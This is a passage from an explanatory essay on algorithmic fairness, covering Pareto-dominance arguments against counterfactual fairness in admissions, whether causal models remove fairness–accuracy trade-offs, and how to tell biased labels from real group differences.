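Sometimes groups really do differ in risk, and ignoring the difference harms the people the constraint is supposed to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women generally go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal records. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overestimates women's risk and can lead to harsher treatment of them, so some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat equally risky people alike.

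Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, make a more general argument. They consider a college with a limited number of places and a group of people who judge its admissions policy. Everyone in this group wants more graduates, and they may also want more students from an under-represented group. For each of them, the value of admitting an applicant is

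P(applicant graduates if admitted) + λ if the applicant belongs to that group,

where λ is zero or more and differs from person to person. (This λ is a preference for diversity, not a penalty weight.) A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another policy that all of them would prefer.

An undominated policy must admit the applicants with the best prospects within each group, because otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group, and everyone would approve. The policy therefore amounts to one cut-off per group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so the college has only one free choice. Counterfactual fairness sets a separate condition for each kind of record, and one choice can satisfy them all only by coincidence.

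Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution, in a precise mathematical sense, every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly dominated by some alternative. They prove the same for path-specific fairness and for two criteria that compare applicants with the same potential outcomes.

They illustrate this with a simulated college that can admit half of its 100,000 applicants, a third of whom are from the under-represented group. Race influences educational opportunities, which influence both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. The only counterfactually fair policy is a lottery that gives everyone a 50% chance of admission. Another policy would produce more graduates and a more diverse class than the lottery.

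In this model, fairness requires a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission. The applicants with the highest chance must have a chance equal to the average over the scores they might have had if their race had been different, and they might have had any score. Since no score gives a higher chance, the average can be this high only if every score in the other group gives the same chance. The fairness condition also applies to the rest of their own group, who must therefore have that chance too.

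More generally, if people with the same record could have had very different counterfactual records, a counterfactually fair policy can depend only on variables that A does not influence, which leaves only the non-descendant predictor. This doesn't happen in the running example, because sex shifts everyone's strength by exactly 2. If it did, the minimum loss of accuracy from counterfactual fairness would rise from 0.25 to 1.25. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception but expect constant shifts to be rare in practice. That expectation is reasonable for test scores. If it is correct, methods that subtract a constant and describe the result as counterfactually fair have a serious problem.

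### What the argument assumes

The theorem does not cover the simple form of interventional fairness, which for admissions requires only that the college admit the same share of applicants under either intervention on race. Because this is a single condition, two cut-offs, one for each group, can satisfy it. In the simulated example, the college could admit the half of each group most likely to graduate. Someone whose λ equals the difference between the two cut-offs would consider this the best possible policy, so no alternative dominates it.

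The same is true in the running example. Suppose the company hires the top tenth of the pool.

| Ranking by | Women among those hired | Average rating | Average true performance if the extra point is bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained predictor | 22% | 3.13 | 2.35 |
| Fair predictor | 50% | 2.98 | 2.48 |

If the ratings are accurate, neither policy dominates the other, and the company has to choose between slightly better performance and many more women. If the extra point is bias, the fair policy is better on both counts. The theorem assumes that we measure the outcome correctly, so it can't be used to dismiss a constraint meant to correct a biased outcome.

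The example also assumes that the people judging the policy disagree about how much diversity matters but rank applicants from the same group in the same order. It assumes, too, that none of them cares whether an applicant would have received the same decision if their race had been different. Someone who does care might accept a policy that produces fewer graduates if it met this condition. Still, few people would accept a lottery when another policy produces more graduates and more diversity, so the example is a strong objection to imposing counterfactual fairness on decisions mechanically.

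Another reply draws on Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions. Counterfactual fairness restricts predictions, and a college can use those predictions alongside other considerations, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) also make this distinction in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* and propose a separate fairness criterion for decisions. This reply only partly succeeds. If fairness leaves the predictor with no useful information about individual applicants, the college can add a diversity target but still can't tell who is likely to graduate.

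Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead put all the goals into the decision-maker's objective and choose the policy with the best expected consequences. They admit that this requires estimating the effects of decisions and finding out what people want, both of which are difficult.

### Does causality remove the trade-off?

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) argues that causal models can soften or resolve the conflict between fairness and accuracy in two ways. One is to block only the unfair paths from the sensitive attribute to the prediction, which reduces the loss of accuracy by leaving the other paths open. The other is to replace accuracy on the observed data with *interventional accuracy*, the accuracy in the population that an intervention would produce.

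Interventional accuracy is a useful measure when the association between A and the outcome is spurious. If region of birth influences both religion and the outcome, religion helps predict the outcome in the observed data. It would not help if we assigned religion by intervention, so a predictor that ignores religion would lose no interventional accuracy.

But the fair predictor also loses interventional accuracy if A affects the outcome. In the running example, suppose men really do perform one point better. Under both do(A = 1) and do(A = 0), the unconstrained predictor has an error of 1 and the fair predictor has an error of 1.25, so the difference is still 0.25. To remove it, we would have to decide that the predictor should aim at performance without the effect of sex, and that decision does not follow from a causal model.

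Binkyte and colleagues support their position with a simulation of hospital readmissions. Age, the sensitive attribute, affects readmission both directly and through laboratory results and type of insurance. Only the path through laboratory results is legitimate. Hospitals also differ in their readmission policies. The causal model, which used only laboratory results and the hospital, had the highest accuracy of the five methods and did best on fairness, privacy and explainability.

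The accuracy comparison is uneven because only the causal model could use the hospital as an input. The others received a measurement that reflects the hospital imperfectly. If every method had the hospital variable, the best unconstrained predictor would be at least as accurate as the causal one, and it should be more accurate because age and insurance both affect readmission in the simulation's equations. Binkyte and colleagues disclose the difference and reply that practitioners know to include the hospital because of the causal graph. That is a good reason to draw a causal graph, but someone could include the hospital without one. They used only one set of equations, so they don't claim that the numbers generalise.

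The paper openly changes the prediction target and acknowledges that some conflicts reflect disagreements about values that causal analysis cannot settle. Its title suggests more than this. With causal models, we can reduce unnecessary loss of accuracy and identify where the rest comes from. But when the sensitive attribute affects the outcome, the remaining loss disappears only if we redefine what we are trying to predict.

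### Telling a biased label from a real difference

We can't tell from the training data whether the extra point for men is bias. Both explanations imply the same equation, Y = N + U + A + e, and therefore the same distribution of A, N, D and Y, so more ratings from the same supervisor would not help. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) defines label bias as the recorded label depending on the sensitive attribute. That definition works if the true outcome doesn't depend on the attribute, but someone has to establish this first.

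The company therefore needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a second measure of performance that is less open to the supervisor's bias. For example, it could count the loads each worker moves. If men and women with the same N and U move the same number, the extra point is probably bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar approach in criminal justice, where developers predict arrests for violent offences because they believe these arrests are less affected by bias than arrests for minor crimes. But the second measure must also cover what matters, and counting loads would miss a real difference in how carefully people work.

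The company could also test the rating process by asking supervisors to rate the same recorded work with the worker's sex hidden, or with a man's name in some cases and a woman's in others. If the gap disappears when supervisors don't know the worker's sex, the supervisors caused it. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention similar experiments that change the name on a job application.

Selection requires different evidence, because a bank that records repayment only for people it lends to has no record of whether the others would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject, though this may be expensive. Reweighting the existing records is cheaper, but it requires knowing each person's chance of getting a loan, and the estimates become unstable when some of those chances are small.

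Even when the evidence is good, the difference it shows may have an unjust cause. Silva gives the example of a business owner who is more likely to default because the local community is prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. The higher risk is real, so ignoring it would make predictions less accurate. If the bank refuses the loan, the applicant bears the consequences of other people's prejudice, but if it grants the loan, it takes on the risk itself. Silva suggests sharing that risk more widely, for example through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for lenders.
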